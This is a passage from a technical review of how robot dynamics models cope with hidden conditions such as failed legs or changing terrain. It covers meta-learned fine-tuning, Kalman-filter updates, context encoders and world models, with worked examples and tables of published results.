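Keeping the same network at every step suits a fixed context only if the networks represent different contexts. If one network had learned to predict the robot that moves right and another the robot that moves left, TS∞ would correctly predict +10 and −10, while TS1 would give the misleading spread of 3.2. When all the networks train on pooled data, each learns the same wide Gaussian around 0. Particles draw new noise from that Gaussian at every step, so both schemes give a spread of about 3.2. Chua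 and colleagues found that the choice of scheme made little difference to performance, but they did not vary the physics within a task, so their result provides little evidence about robots with hidden contexts.

Even a model with the correct peaks can fail if the planner picks a new peak at each step. Huang warns that this mixes "left" and "right" futures in one trajectory, and avoids it by drawing one component of the mixture for the whole predicted trajectory. Huang also trains the model so that its direct prediction several steps ahead agrees with a chain of its one-step predictions. The two should agree for a Markov process, but they should disagree when the state leaves out a fixed context. In the push example, a correct direct prediction for step ten is +10 or −10, while the chain gives the spread around 0. Adding the context to the state would remove the conflict.

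A fixed context is an approximation, because a leg may fail halfway through a plan or the robot may cross patches of ice a few steps wide. A model of patchy ice would have to let the context change during the trajectory, but only about as often as the robot moves onto or off the ice, not at random on every step.

### Does the model have to represent every peak?

Seo and colleagues conclude from the ant clusters that a robust model must be able to approximate the multimodal distribution. They criticise earlier methods that infer the context or fine-tune the model for not doing so explicitly. The clusters alone don't justify this conclusion. They describe what can happen when the robot has no evidence about which leg has failed. Once it has a record h of its recent states and actions, the prediction becomes

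p(s′ | s, a, h) = ∫ p(c | h) p_c(s′ | s, a) dc

If only one context is plausible given the record, the distribution of outcomes has only one peak. A model that receives the inferred context as an extra input can then predict the outcome with an ordinary Gaussian.

Some evidence supports inferring the context instead. In Lee and colleagues' tests, adding a context encoder greatly improved PETS on altered HalfCheetahs, although each network still predicted a single Gaussian. Seo and colleagues' method, T-MCL, has several specialised prediction heads, each of which predicts a single Gaussian. The heads preserve the different contexts during training, but the planner uses only the head that best fits recent experience, not the full mixture. However, Seo and colleagues found that a context encoder did not consistently improve on PETS when training covered only a few separate contexts, so inferring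 the context is not always easier.

The full mixture of possible outcomes matters most before the robot has evidence about its fault. Suppose the robot can jump across a gap onto a ledge one unit wide, but a hidden fault will make it land one unit to the left or right of where it aims. A successful jump earns 10, a fall earns 0 and a safe detour earns 6.

| What the model predicts | What the planner chooses | Expected reward |
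|---|---|---|
| The average landing point | Jump, aiming at the centre | 0 |
| Both landing points, equally likely | Detour | 6 |
| One landing point, because the context is known | Jump, aiming one unit to the other side | 10 |

If the model predicts only the average outcome, the planner calculates a perfect landing, but the robot misses on one side or the other. If the model predicts both peaks, the planner can calculate that aiming at the centre always fails and that aiming to one side works half the time, for an expected reward of 5, so the detour is better. Huang describes this as the difference between the cost of the expected future and the expected cost over the possible futures. Predicting both peaks prevents the fall, but the jump is worthwhile only when the context is known.

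The robot could also make a small test push before deciding which way to jump. If the push reduced the reward by 1 and revealed the fault, the robot could jump correctly and earn 9 in total. Ordinary MPC would not find this plan, because it scores one fixed sequence of actions against all the possible contexts. A test push followed by a jump in a direction chosen beforehand has an expected reward of only 4. Replanning lets the robot use information it happens to gather, but does not make it seek that information.

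After the evidence arrives, a single prediction is usually enough, but the predicted distribution can still have several peaks even when the context is known. Kégl and colleagues found that several peaks were useful near sudden jumps in Acrobot's state. Acrobot is deterministic, but the peaks helped because a tiny prediction error near a jump can lead to a completely different future. A foot that may either catch on an edge or clear it could cause the same difficulty.

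The other exception is a context that never occurred in training. In the CrippledAnt test, even if a model reproduced the training mixture perfectly, its predicted distribution would have no peak for the failure of the fourth leg. Inferring the context may not help either, since the model has never learned how the ant moves without the use of that leg.

How soon a robot can stop using the mixture depends on its actions. An ant robot standing still may show no sign of a failed motor in one leg, and walking reveals the fault only once the gait uses that leg.

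## Can a model be fine-tuned fast enough while the robot moves?

Every movement gives the robot a new training example, so a robot with a failed leg soon has data about its changed body. Fast fine-tuning uses data from the last few moments to update the model's parameters during operation. But neural networks usually need large amounts of data and many updates to learn anything useful. Nagabandi and Clavera (2019), in *Robots that learn to adapt*, give this as the reason plain gradient descent on the weights doesn't work.

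Nagabandi and colleagues addressed the problem with meta-learning in 2018 (published in 2019). They trained a model so that a small update from little data would make it accurate in a new context. For their simulated robots, they used a network with three hidden layers of 512 units and more than 500,000 weights. A single update changes the weights using only the last 16 or 32 transitions.

### How meta-training prepares the model

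Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that predict well on average over all the data. Meta-training looks for parameters that predict well after an update. It repeats four steps:

1. Draw a stretch of M + K consecutive time steps from a recorded trajectory.
2. Use the first M steps to update the parameters from θ to θ′.
3. Measure how well θ′ predicts the next K steps.
4. Adjust the starting point θ to reduce that prediction error.

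The objective is

minimise over θ and ψ: E[ L(next K steps; θ′) ], where θ′ = u_ψ(last M steps; θ)

Here L is in effect the average squared prediction error, u is the update rule, and ψ is the rule's parameters. The expectation E averages over the recorded stretches. The starting parameters θ don't need to predict well before the update.

The paper tests two update rules. In the gradient-based adaptive learner, GrBAL, the update is one step of gradient descent with step size α:

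θ′ = θ − α ∇L(last M steps; θ)

This update rule comes from model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), a general method from 2017. The step size was 0.01 for the simulated cheetah and 0.001 for the ant. The error in step 3 depends on θ through the update, so meta-training has to differentiate through the update, which requires second derivatives.

The recurrence-based adaptive learner, ReBAL, uses a recurrent network, which reads the M steps in order and keeps a memory vector called the hidden state. New data changes the hidden state but not the network's weights. The network therefore adapts using an update rule learned during meta-training instead of gradient descent.

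Earlier meta-learning methods generally needed a designer to define the separate tasks, and adapted over whole episodes. Nagabandi and colleagues treat every short stretch of movement as a possible new task with its own constant context. For the cheetah, M and K are both 32, so a stretch is 64 steps, or 0.64 seconds at the 0.01-second time step implied by the reward function. If a joint fails once in the middle of a 1,000-step episode, only about 7% of the possible stretches include the change. The context is less likely to stay constant within a stretch when the ground changes every few strides.

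### One update by hand

Consider again a robot that moves along a line, with the model s′ = s + θa. The model starts with θ = 1, but the motor has fallen to half strength, so the true value is 0.5. The robot applies a = 1. The model predicts a movement of 1, and the robot moves 0.5. The squared error is (0.5 − θ)², and its gradient at θ = 1 is

−2 (0.5 − 1) = 1

With a step size of 0.25, the updated value is θ′ = 1 − 0.25 × 1 = 0.75, which halves the error in θ. After the update, each step of replanning leaves a third of the remaining distance to the goal instead of half.

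If the robot applies a = 0, the model correctly predicts no movement, so the gradient is 0 and θ stays at 1. The robot has to use the motor to learn that the motor is weak. Large actions can make the update overshoot. One update multiplies the error in θ by 1 − 2αa². At a = 2 the factor is −1, so θ jumps from 1 to 0 and ends up as far from the true value as before. The step size α therefore has to suit the actions the robot usually takes, and meta-training can learn α along with θ.

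A partial correction can even make control worse. Suppose the motor runs backwards at half strength, so the true value of θ is −0.5. With a = 1, the same update gives θ = 0.25, which is closer to the truth but still has the wrong sign. The model now predicts that actions have little effect, so the controller commands larger actions, still in the wrong direction. The distance to the goal triples at each step, whereas it grew by half with the old model.

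It takes a model with at least two parameters to show why the starting point matters so much. Suppose the predicted movement is w·v·a, and the update changes only w. The starting points w = 1, v = 1 and w = 0.5, v = 2 make identical predictions, so ordinary training doesn't favour either. But with a = 1 and a step size of 0.125, one update changes the first model's predicted movement from 1 to 0.875, and the second model's from 1 to 0.5, the correct value. Meta-training would favour the second starting point. A large network also has many parameter settings that predict almost equally well but respond differently to an update.

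### Update, plan once, reset

At each time step during deployment, the robot fine-tunes the model on the last M transitions, plans with it and executes the first planned action. It then records the new transition and resets the model's parameters to their meta-trained values.

In simulation, the planner was model predictive path integral control (MPPI), which samples many action sequences and averages them, weighting those with better predicted outcomes more heavily. For the cheetah, it sampled 2,500 sequences of 15 steps. Nagabandi and colleagues say the plan should be shorter than K because the updated model is valid only in the current context. The cheetah's settings follow this rule, but the settings listed for GrBAL on the ant are 15-step plans with K = 10, so the last third of each plan extends beyond the steps scored in meta-training.

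Resetting keeps a bad update from affecting later ones. It also matches the training, which prepared the model for one update from a particular starting point. But it limits how much the robot can learn. In the example with the weak motor, θ returns to 1 and then moves to 0.75 at every time step. Without the reset, repeated updates would bring it to 0.625, then 0.5625, approaching 0.5. If the robot stood still for M steps, the window would contain only zero actions and θ would stay at 1, as if the motor had recovered. Nagabandi and Clavera acknowledge a related limitation, which is that the robot performs no better in a condition it has met many times than it did the first time.

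The window also delays the correction. M/2 steps after the failure, half of the transitions in the window still come from the healthy motor, so the average gradient is 0.5 and the update gives θ = 0.875. A longer window averages out more noise but takes longer to fill with data from the new context. In tests on the cheetah, performance differed little across several window lengths.

### Failures in simulation

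*Learning to Adapt in Dynamic, Real-World Environments via Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, a workshop version of the paper by Nagabandi, Abbeel and colleagues, lists all the simulated conditions.

| Body | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Cheetah with a disabled joint | A random joint fails in each episode | A joint seen in training, an unseen joint, a switch between joints mid-run |
| Cheetah on slopes | Gentle slopes, up and down | A gentle climb, a steep climb, a steep hill up and down |
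| Cheetah on a pier | Floating blocks with varied damping and friction | One particular arrangement of blocks |
| Ant with a crippled leg | A random leg fails in each episode | A leg seen in training, an unseen leg, a failure mid-run |
| Arm with seven joints, carrying an object | Random forces on the object | A constant low force, a force three times stronger than in training, a force that changes every 50 steps |

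The most informative baseline is dynamic evaluation, which uses the same architecture and planner as GrBAL but trains the model without meta-training. At run time, it fine-tunes the model with a gradient step at each time step, using the last M transitions. Comparing it with GrBAL therefore shows what meta-training adds.

With data equivalent to 1.5 to 3 hours of real experience, dynamic evaluation handled unseen conditions better than a fixed model. It did worse than the fixed model when the physics changed during the run, a result that Nagabandi and colleagues attribute to its slow adaptation. Their approach beat both in every comparison. GrBAL did better overall than ReBAL, though ReBAL did well where a longer sequence of inputs helped to identify the current conditions.

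The researchers also compared these methods with an "oracle", a plain model trained on unlimited data from the test environment alone. Their approach beat the oracle on the pier and when the ant's leg failed mid-run, probably because a fixed model averages over contexts that the state does not distinguish, such as blocks with different friction.

For the pier, the steep hill and the ant with an unseen failed leg, GrBAL's prediction error over the next K steps was lower after the update than before it.

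It is less clear how much less data the methods need. The paper says they need 1,000 times less than model-free methods, but also that the model-free methods trained on about two days of experience. That is only 16 to 32 times the 1.5 to 3 hours used by the paper's methods. Elsewhere, the paper gives a factor of roughly ten for learning a single task. The model-free version of meta-learning also eventually did better on the crippled ant.

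Even with meta-learning, variety in training mattered. In a separate test with the arm, the researchers trained several models on equal amounts of data with different ranges of disturbing force. The model trained on the widest range performed best, and the one trained without disturbances performed worst. Three models with intermediate ranges performed about equally well under a constant force that was absent from their training, so meta-learning allowed some extrapolation.

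### The six-legged robot

Nagabandi and colleagues then tested GrBAL on a real six-legged millirobot. The robot is fast, its parts wear out, and no two can be manufactured with exactly the same dynamics. One motor drives the three legs on each side, so an action is two target speeds. The state has 24 numbers, including the body's position and velocity, the motor readings and the battery voltage. A motion-capture system tracked the robot while an external computer ran the model, planned actions by random shooting, and sent commands by radio ten times a second.

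For training, the robot moved at random for about 30 minutes each on carpet, styrofoam and turf. The researchers first tested the model on those same surfaces. The table gives a score for following each path, and a lower score means the robot stayed closer to it. Each cell lists the score for GrBAL first, then the score for the plain model.

| Surface | Left turn | Straight line | Zigzag | Figure of eight |
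|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpet | 4.07 / 3.94 | 3.26 / 3.26 | 7.08 / 6.56 | 5.28 / 5.21 |
| Styrofoam | 3.90 / 4.09 | 3.75 / 4.06 | 7.55 / 7.48 | 6.01 / 6.54 |
| Turf | 1.99 / 1.87 | 1.65 / 1.69 | 2.79 / 3.52 | 3.40 / 2.61 |

GrBAL had the lower cost in five cases and the plain model in six, with one tie. Their average costs were almost identical, at 4.23 and 4.24, so fine-tuning neither helped nor hurt overall on familiar terrain.

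In conditions absent from training, however, the robot followed its path much better with GrBAL than with either the plain model or dynamic evaluation. These conditions were a missing leg, a slope, a payload to pull, and a miscalibrated estimate of the robot's own pose. The update reduced the sideways drift from the missing leg and kept the robot from sliding down the slope. The missing-leg test is a stronger test of unseen conditions than the one on the simulated ant, because the robot's training included no leg failures, while the ant had trained with other legs disabled.

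However, the robot can compensate for drift just by changing the balance between its two motor speeds, while a robot with separate motors in every leg may need to find a new gait. The researchers also don't state how many trials they ran for these comparisons, so it is hard to judge how consistent the advantage was.

The speed of adaptation is also easy to overstate. Nagabandi and Clavera describe it as taking a few time steps, or milliseconds, but this robot receives ten commands a second, so each step lasts 100 milliseconds. A 16-step window, the length used for the simulated ant, would cover 1.6 seconds.

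### Starting from the nearest known condition

GrBAL starts every update from the same parameters, regardless of how the robot has changed. Anne, Wilkinson and Li (2021), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Motor Control in Changing Robot Dynamics and Environments*, gave the model an extra input, a learned vector for each training condition. At every time step, the robot finds the vector with which the model best predicts its recent transitions. It then fine-tunes that vector and the network's weights.

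The meta-training used Reptile, a simpler method than MAML. Reptile trains the network on data from one condition, then moves the shared starting point a small way towards the resulting parameters. Repeating this across conditions brings the starting point close to good parameters for each of them, without computing second derivatives.

The method controlled a simulated four-legged robot at 50 decisions a second in tests of normal walking, a blocked hip motor, slippery ground and outside forces. Over 20 episodes, the robot travelled an average of 5.1 metres with the adaptive model and 2.6 metres with a model trained only in the normal condition. This comparison does not isolate the benefit of meta-learning, because the adaptive model had also trained on more varied data. Earlier work had used a similar method on a real four-legged robot, but adjusted a preset gait only once every two seconds.

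### Training a policy on an adaptive model

Planning after each update takes a lot of computation because every action requires thousands of predictions. *Meta-Model-Based Meta-Policy Optimization*, or M3PO, instead uses an adaptive model to train a policy, which then outputs each action directly.

Like ReBAL, M3PO keeps its weights fixed during operation and adapts through a recurrent network. The network takes the last ten steps as input, and its output goes into both the model and the policy. Training repeatedly starts from a recorded real history, from which the policy chooses an action and the model predicts the next state and reward. The policy then learns from these imagined transitions. Because the policy receives the recent history, it can learn to respond differently after a leg fails.

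The imagined trajectories last only one step, which gave the best results in most of the six test environments. Trajectories generated entirely by the model did much worse.

The tests include the ant whose failed leg changes every 15 seconds, and a two-legged walker whose body mass and ground friction change just as often. With up to 200,000 training samples, M3PO achieved higher returns than both the model-free meta-learning method PEARL and GrBAL's approach, which scored poorly here. With millions of samples, PEARL overtook M3PO in three of the six environments, though not on the crippled ant. The researchers suspect that model errors limited M3PO's policy. Gradually replacing imagined transitions with real ones let M3PO match or outperform PEARL.

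These tests, like the paper's proof, only cover failures from the same set used in training, so they don't include the failure of a leg that always worked during training.

### Updating only a small part of the model

GrBAL is still used as a baseline, for example in *MetaKoopman* (2026), which gives it 16 recent steps for adaptation. But much recent work avoids updating a whole network while the robot moves. *VertiAdaptor* (2026), on driving over rough terrain, notes that gradient-based adaptation often takes too much onboard computing time and may fail to converge.

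Levy, Gibson and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Learning Online Dynamics Model Adaptation in Off-Road Autonomous Driving*, updated only a few numbers in a model of a full-size off-road vehicle. The model calculates the tyre forces from physics and adds a correction from a neural network:

correction = Σᵢ (wᵢ + θᵢ) Wᵢ Φ(x) + b + θ_b

Φ(x) is the output of the network's second-to-last layer, and the matrices Wᵢ are alternative last layers. Meta-training fixes these matrices, their usual weights wᵢ and the usual offset b. During driving, the vehicle changes only θᵢ and θ_b, which adjust the mixture of last layers and the offset.

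Because the correction depends linearly on these numbers, a Kalman filter can update them. This is a standard method for estimating changing quantities from noisy measurements. For the robot on a line, its update is

θ′ = θ + G (s′ − s − θa), where G = Pa / (Pa² + R)

P is the uncertainty in θ and R is the variance of the measurement noise. With θ = 1, a true value of 0.5 and a = 1, equal values of P and R give θ′ = 0.75, the same as the gradient step. If P is 25 times R, θ′ is about 0.52. The filter takes larger steps when the measurements are reliable, and meta-training tunes its noise settings on driving data. The filter doesn't reset θ at every step, so information can accumulate.

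Levy and colleagues trained the model on 9.5 hours of driving over sand, mud, gravel and vegetation. On the vehicle, the filter updated the model five times a second, while the planner ran 30 times a second. The table gives averages over four runs of three laps each. The rollover limit is a minimum load on the wheels on each side.

| Measure | No adaptation | Meta-learned adaptation |
|---|---|---|
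| Time for three laps | 154.6 s | 130.9 s |
| Error at the end of the predicted path | 4.88 m | 3.10 m |
| Times over the track boundary | 8.0 | 3.3 |
| Times over the rollover limit | 13 | 3.8 |
| Time beyond the rollover limit | 6.64 s | 0.85 s |

The vehicle was faster and safer with meta-learned adaptation, but these runs did not include adaptation without meta-learning. The simulated tests compared no adaptation, ordinary adaptation and meta-learned adaptation, with 25 runs on each of four maps. On gentle terrain with many obstacles, the prediction errors were 7.62, 4.45 and 2.19 metres respectively. On steep terrain with many obstacles, both forms of adaptation roughly halved the error, to 4.64 and 4.65 metres, so meta-learning gave no further improvement.

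More accurate predictions did not always make the simulated vehicle faster. On that steep map, the vehicle took 105.9 seconds with meta-learned adaptation and 86.2 seconds without it, but adaptation reduced the number of times it crossed the rollover limit from 9.9 to 6.2. The filter also can't learn from uninformative movement. For example, when a = 0, G is 0 and θ does not change. Levy and colleagues describe the same limitation in the real vehicle, since driving straight on flat ground may reveal too little about the terrain.

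*Zero to Autonomy in Real-Time* (2025) also updates only a set of coefficients, which are the weights in a sum of learned functions called a function encoder. Recursive least squares adjusts them at every control step. On a small wheeled robot and in simulation, the method adapted faster and more effectively than MAML. But its predictions took longer to compute, which lowered the control rate, and the robot drove only at moderate speeds. *MetaPusher* (2026) applies online adaptation to pushing unfamiliar objects. The robot starts with no data about the object and improves both the model and a long-range plan as it pushes.

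Another approach leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small network to correct its predictions. Lanier, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting World Models with Latent-State Dynamics Residuals*, did this with ReDRAW, a world model trained in simulation. ReDRAW's compressed state consists of discrete variables, and the model scores each possible value to determine its probability. The correction network adds to these scores, and a policy then trains on the corrected predictions.

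The ReDRAW experiments used about 17 minutes of driving data from a small wheeled robot with a camera. In the hardest test, which reversed the effect of every command, ReDRAW was the only method that completed laps. Fine-tuning another world model, DreamerV3, on the same data failed. In simulation, ordinary fine-tuning sometimes helped at first but eventually overfitted the small dataset. ReDRAW kept its performance through three million updates when it had 40,000 steps of data, though it could overfit with only 10,000 steps.

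This adaptation happens offline, so it can't help a robot in the seconds after a failure. Lanier and colleagues also suggest that a small correction may capture only conceptually simple changes. Reversing the robot's commands is a large change but a simple one, because the same rule applies to every action. A broken leg may affect only the parts of a gait that put weight on it, so it could require a more complex correction.

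## Can a model infer the hidden conditions from recent experience?

Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters after the physics has changed. A robot can instead keep the parameters fixed, estimate the hidden conditions from its last few movements, and give that estimate to the model as an extra input. This needs no gradient steps during operation, but the estimate is only useful if the model learned during training how those conditions affect the robot's movement.

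### Exact inference as the ideal

Suppose a robot's motor is equally likely to be normal or reversed. A push moves the robot +1 if the motor is normal and −1 if it is reversed, and each measurement has random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The robot pushes once and measures +0.8. This measurement is e^1.6, or about 4.95, times as likely with a normal motor as with a reversed one. The probability that the motor is normal therefore rises from 0.50 to 4.95/5.95, or 0.83. A second measurement of +0.8 raises it to 0.96, and a third to 0.99.

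The same calculation works for any list of contexts. After a record h of t transitions, Bayes' rule gives

p(c | h) ∝ p(c) × p_c(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × … × p_c(s_t | s_{t−1}, a_{t−1})

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each context by the probability of each recorded transition under that context, then rescales the results to sum to 1. The Kalman filter described earlier does this calculation exactly for a linear model with Gaussian noise.

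How fast the belief changes depends on the robot's actions. If a push of size a moves the robot by +a or −a, depending on the hidden condition, each measurement changes the log odds by 2a²/σ² on average, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Doubling the push therefore quadruples the average change, and measurements taken while the robot stands still don't change the odds at all.

The rule above also assumes that the context never changes. After 100 measurements of +0.8, the robot would need 100 measurements of −0.8 to return to a belief of 0.50 that the motor is normal. If it instead allows a 1% chance of a change at every step, three measurements of −0.8 bring that belief below 0.50, however long the motor had worked before. Using only the most recent transitions has a similar effect because it discards old evidence.

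Bayes' rule can also make the robot confident in a wrong model. Suppose the motor is running at 30% of its normal strength, which is not on the list of possibilities. After ten measurements averaging +0.3, the robot is 99.8% sure that the motor is normal and still predicts a movement of 1 for each push.

Exact inference requires a transition law for every possible context, which a designer rarely has. A network can learn the useful part of the calculation from data. In the example with two motors, the prediction with the lowest expected squared error is tanh(S), where S is the sum of the measurements so far. This prediction is 0 before the robot moves, 0.66 after one measurement of +0.8 and 0.98 after three such measurements. A network that receives past measurements as input and trains on both kinds of robot can learn this function without labels identifying each robot's motor.

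### The context-aware dynamics model

The context-aware dynamics model (CaDM) of Lee and colleagues (2020) uses two networks. The first, a context encoder, turns the last 5 or 10 transitions into a vector z of ten numbers. Its inputs are the actions and the changes in state, which worked better than the states themselves. The second, the dynamics model, predicts the next state from the current state, the action and z.

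The encoder never receives the true mass or friction. It learns from prediction errors, because both networks train together to minimise

average over the next M steps of: −log f(s_{i+1} | s_i, a_i, z) − β log b(s_i | s_{i+1}, a_i, z)

Here f is the forward model used for planning, and b is a backward model that predicts the previous state from the next one. M is 5 or 10, and β sets the weight of the backward term.

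The forward term trains the encoder to capture whatever helps predict the robot's movement. The backward term trains it to produce a vector that also helps predict the previous state, which depends on the same physics. For a robot that follows s′ = s + θa, the backward law is s = s′ − θa, so both predictions require the motor strength θ. Lee and colleagues added the backward term to reduce the risk that the encoder focuses too much on the forward dynamics seen in training.

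Using the same vector z to predict all M future steps makes it describe lasting conditions. Information about the robot's latest posture might help predict the next step but not one ten steps later, whereas information about the robot's mass would help with every step. Each prediction starts from a recorded state, so errors do not compound. In an ablation on the extreme HalfCheetah test, the full loss gave the highest returns, ahead of versions that lacked the backward term or the future steps.

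How the model uses the history also matters. Lee and colleagues tested a plain model that received past transitions directly as extra inputs. In the moderate HalfCheetah test, this model's average return was 761, compared with 1,027 for the plain model without history and 1,556 for the plain model with the encoder. Access to past transitions was therefore not enough for the network to use them well.

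### Where the encoder improves control

The table compares PETS with and without the context encoder. Each entry is the average return over five training runs, followed by the standard deviation between runs.

| Body | Moderate, PETS | Moderate, with encoder | Extreme, PETS | Extreme, with encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 171 ± 19 | 187 ± 11 | 143 ± 24 | 149 ± 26 |
| Pendulum | −986 ± 64 | −706 ± 42 | −1,221 ± 31 | −1,098 ± 47 |
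| HalfCheetah | 2,020 ± 275 | 7,087 ± 1,496 | 1,422 ± 163 | 4,662 ± 784 |
| Ant | 1,075 ± 104 | 2,121 ± 60 | 857 ± 67 | 1,201 ± 22 |
| HalfCheetah with a crippled joint | 1,917 ± 328 | 2,619 ± 647 | 1,228 ± 35 | 1,294 ± 215 |
| SlimHumanoid | 759 ± 529 | 904 ± 344 | 810 ± 363 | 815 ± 275 |

The encoder more than tripled the return on HalfCheetah in both tests and roughly doubled it on Ant in the moderate test, gains much larger than the variation between runs. On HalfCheetah with a crippled joint, the gain in the extreme test was only 66, well within that variation. The differences on SlimHumanoid and in the extreme CartPole test are also too small to count as gains.

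An encoder can raise return without making a model more robust. On HalfCheetah, the encoder cut the loss of return between the training range and the moderate test from 54% to 14%. On Ant, it increased that loss from 9% to 26%, because return rose in both settings but rose more in the training range. The masses also varied during training, so the encoder had to identify the context there.

Lee and colleagues expect the method to work in nearby unseen contexts because they assume that similar contexts behave similarly. This assumption is reasonable for masses and damping but doubtful for a joint that never failed in training, which may explain why the gain almost vanished in the extreme crippled-joint test.

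On CartPole, training under a wider range of conditions improved the plain model in unseen conditions only when it was combined with the encoder. When Lee and colleagues plotted the encoder's vectors, those from carts with different push forces formed clearly separate groups.

### Removing information that is not about the context

Even when predictions are good, the vector may describe more than the context. Recent states and actions also help to predict the next few steps, so the encoder may store them in the vector. *A Relational Intervention Approach for Unsupervised Dynamics Generalization in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Guo, Gong and Tao, 2022) reports this problem in CaDM. On Pendulum, vectors from the same environment did not form clear groups. Training could pull matching vectors together if each recording had a label for its environment, but such labels are often unavailable.

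The relational intervention approach (RIA) relies on two stretches of one trajectory coming from the same environment, which holds if the physics stays constant. A small network called the relational head takes two vectors and outputs a similarity score h between 0 and 1. Training raises the score for pairs from the same trajectory and lowers it for pairs from different trajectories. This removes information that changes during a trajectory, such as posture, but it also pushes apart vectors from different trajectories that share the same mass.

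To find such matches, RIA swaps the vectors. It gives the dynamics model the same states and actions with vector z_i and then with z_j, and measures the average difference d between the predictions. If the two vectors have the same effect on the predicted movement, they probably describe the same physics. The difference becomes a weight

w = exp(−d / 0.6)

after RIA has scaled d by its variance in the training batch. A scaled difference of 0.06 gives a weight of 0.90, and a difference of 1.2 gives 0.14. For each pair, the relation loss is

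−[q log h + (1 − q) log(1 − h)]

where q is 1 for two vectors from the same trajectory and w for two from different trajectories. The total loss adds this to the ordinary prediction loss, along with a term that reduces d for pairs from the same trajectory.

The weights come from a model that is still learning, so they may be poor early in training. The method also requires the context to stay constant within each training trajectory. If a leg failed halfway through a trajectory, the loss would pull the vectors from before and after the failure together, even though they should differ.

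The next table compares CaDM with RIA in unseen conditions. The clustering score is the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 when groups of vectors match the true environments perfectly and about 0 when they match no better than chance.

| Body | Return, CaDM | Return, RIA | Clustering, CaDM | Clustering, RIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −714 | −588 | 0.52 | 0.94 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,877 | 10,859 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
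| HalfCheetah with a crippled joint | 3,656 | 4,819 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Hopper (one-legged) | 845 | 1,057 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| SlimHumanoid | 859 | 2,433 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

On Ant, for which the paper gives no clustering score, the return rose from 1,660 to 3,298. RIA also had the lowest prediction error on all six bodies. A version given the true environment labels had similar returns, so the estimated matches seem to have been good enough for control. RIA's advantage over T-MCL, the method with several prediction heads, was smaller, at 6% to 21%.

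The clustering scores only partly support Guo and colleagues' explanation for these gains. On SlimHumanoid, the return almost tripled even though the vectors' grouping by environment was still close to random. The extra losses may have helped the dynamics model in some other way, or the vectors may have contained useful information about the physics without forming separate groups.

The baseline figures also need care. Guo and colleagues report ten runs for RIA and three for CaDM. However, their CaDM returns on HalfCheetah, Ant and SlimHumanoid are within three points of the averages of Lee and colleagues' moderate and extreme results, so they may have come from the earlier paper. On the crippled HalfCheetah, the same average is 1,956, far below the 3,656 they list. Their table also gives CaDM and T-MCL the same standard deviation on that body, 856.2, probably because of a copying error.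 The size of RIA's gain after joint failures is therefore uncertain. Its tests did include unseen failures, since training covered failures in four of HalfCheetah's six joints and the other two failed only in the test.

### Context in world models

Dreamer-type world models already have a form of memory, a recurrent state that the network updates after every action. In principle, this state can accumulate evidence about the context. *Dreaming of Many Worlds* (Prasanna, Farid and colleagues, 2024) studied how well DreamerV3 coped with unseen physics, starting with the easier case in which the robot knows the context's value.

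One study compared three versions of a learned dynamics model. The first gave the context c directly to the recurrent update, the policy and the networks that predict observations and rewards. The second only added c to each observation, and the third left c hidden. The imagined trajectories that train the policy contain no new observations, so in the second version the recurrent state must retain the context for a whole trajectory. The tests varied pole length and gravity on CartPole, and motor strength and gravity on a simulated walker. Giving the context directly to the model improved the policies' performance in unseen conditions.

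A known condition can also help a robot infer one that it cannot measure. Prasanna and colleagues give the example of a delivery robot carrying a load of known mass. The robot can estimate the friction of the ground from the torque at its wheels and its resulting speed. If the mass were also unknown, a slow start could mean either a heavy load or a slippery floor.

*Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (Röder, Benad and colleagues, 2025) removed the need to know the context. Its method, DALI, adds to DreamerV3 an encoder that turns the last K observations and actions into a context vector. As in CaDM, the encoder learns by helping to predict the next observation. In the shallow version of DALI, the world model uses the vector only to interpret the current observation. In the deep version, the recurrent update, the reward predictor and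 the policy also receive the vector.

They argue that DreamerV3's own recurrent state is poorly suited to inferring the context. It has a fixed size and must also represent the robot's current motion, so it may capture information about gravity or friction late or lose it. Schäfer and colleagues' result on slippery floors, described earlier, fits this argument.

Röder and colleagues report that DALI outperformed methods that ignore the context by up to 96.4%, though this maximum does not indicate what to expect on a typical task. DALI also often beat methods that received the true context values when those values lay outside the training range. This may be because those methods were not trained on such values, whereas DALI's encoder responds to how the robot moves.

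The DALI paper also proves that a short window of recent experience can capture nearly all the information about the context. The proof assumes that the context stays fixed throughout the episode, that observations far apart in time are nearly independent, and that the robot explores enough for different contexts to produce distinguishable movements. The paper also proves that DALI's recurrent state retains at least as much information about the context as DreamerV3's, minus an amount that shrinks as the window grows, but this doesn't establish that DALI retains more.

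### Adaptation within the input

A sequence model, such as a recurrent network or a transformer, can also adapt without a separate context encoder. It receives the recent history along with the current state and action, so its predictions change with the history while its weights stay fixed. This is called in-context adaptation, and it can work because training a network to predict accurately across many contexts rewards it for inferring which one applies, as the tanh(S) example shows. ReBAL and the version of DreamerV3 with a hidden context both adapt this way.

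A network given the history may not use it well. In *Counterfactual World Models*, Balestriero, Varaku and LeCun (2026) tested a predictor with two attention blocks, the main component of a transformer, on a simulated robot hand. Half of the variance of a hidden disturbance persisted from one step to the next, so earlier camera frames contained useful evidence about it. Yet when the input increased from one frame to three, the share of variance that the model explained changed by only −2.3 to +2.1 percentage points. Three frames is a very short history, so a longer one might have helped. Still, the result agrees with Lee and colleagues' finding that past transitions alone made a plain model worse on HalfCheetah.

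### Carrying an error over to another action

The main proposal of Balestriero and colleagues does not estimate the context at all. Suppose a boat steers left and a hidden current carries it two metres further downstream than the model predicted. To predict where the boat would have ended up by steering right, the method takes the model's prediction for steering right and adds the same two metres. For an observed transition from s to s′ under action a, the prediction for another action a′ is

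s′ + μ(s, a′) − μ(s, a)

where μ is the model's ordinary prediction. The difference between the two predictions gives the effect of changing the action, and the observed outcome s′ already includes the effect of the current.

This answers a counterfactual question, namely what would have happened under another action with everything else unchanged. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) points out that driving world models usually generate a new future from the shared history and ignore what actually happened next. According to *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), a true counterfactual requires a well-calibrated probability distribution over the hidden factors. The additive rule avoids estimating that distribution by assuming that the hidden disturbance has the same effect whatever the action.

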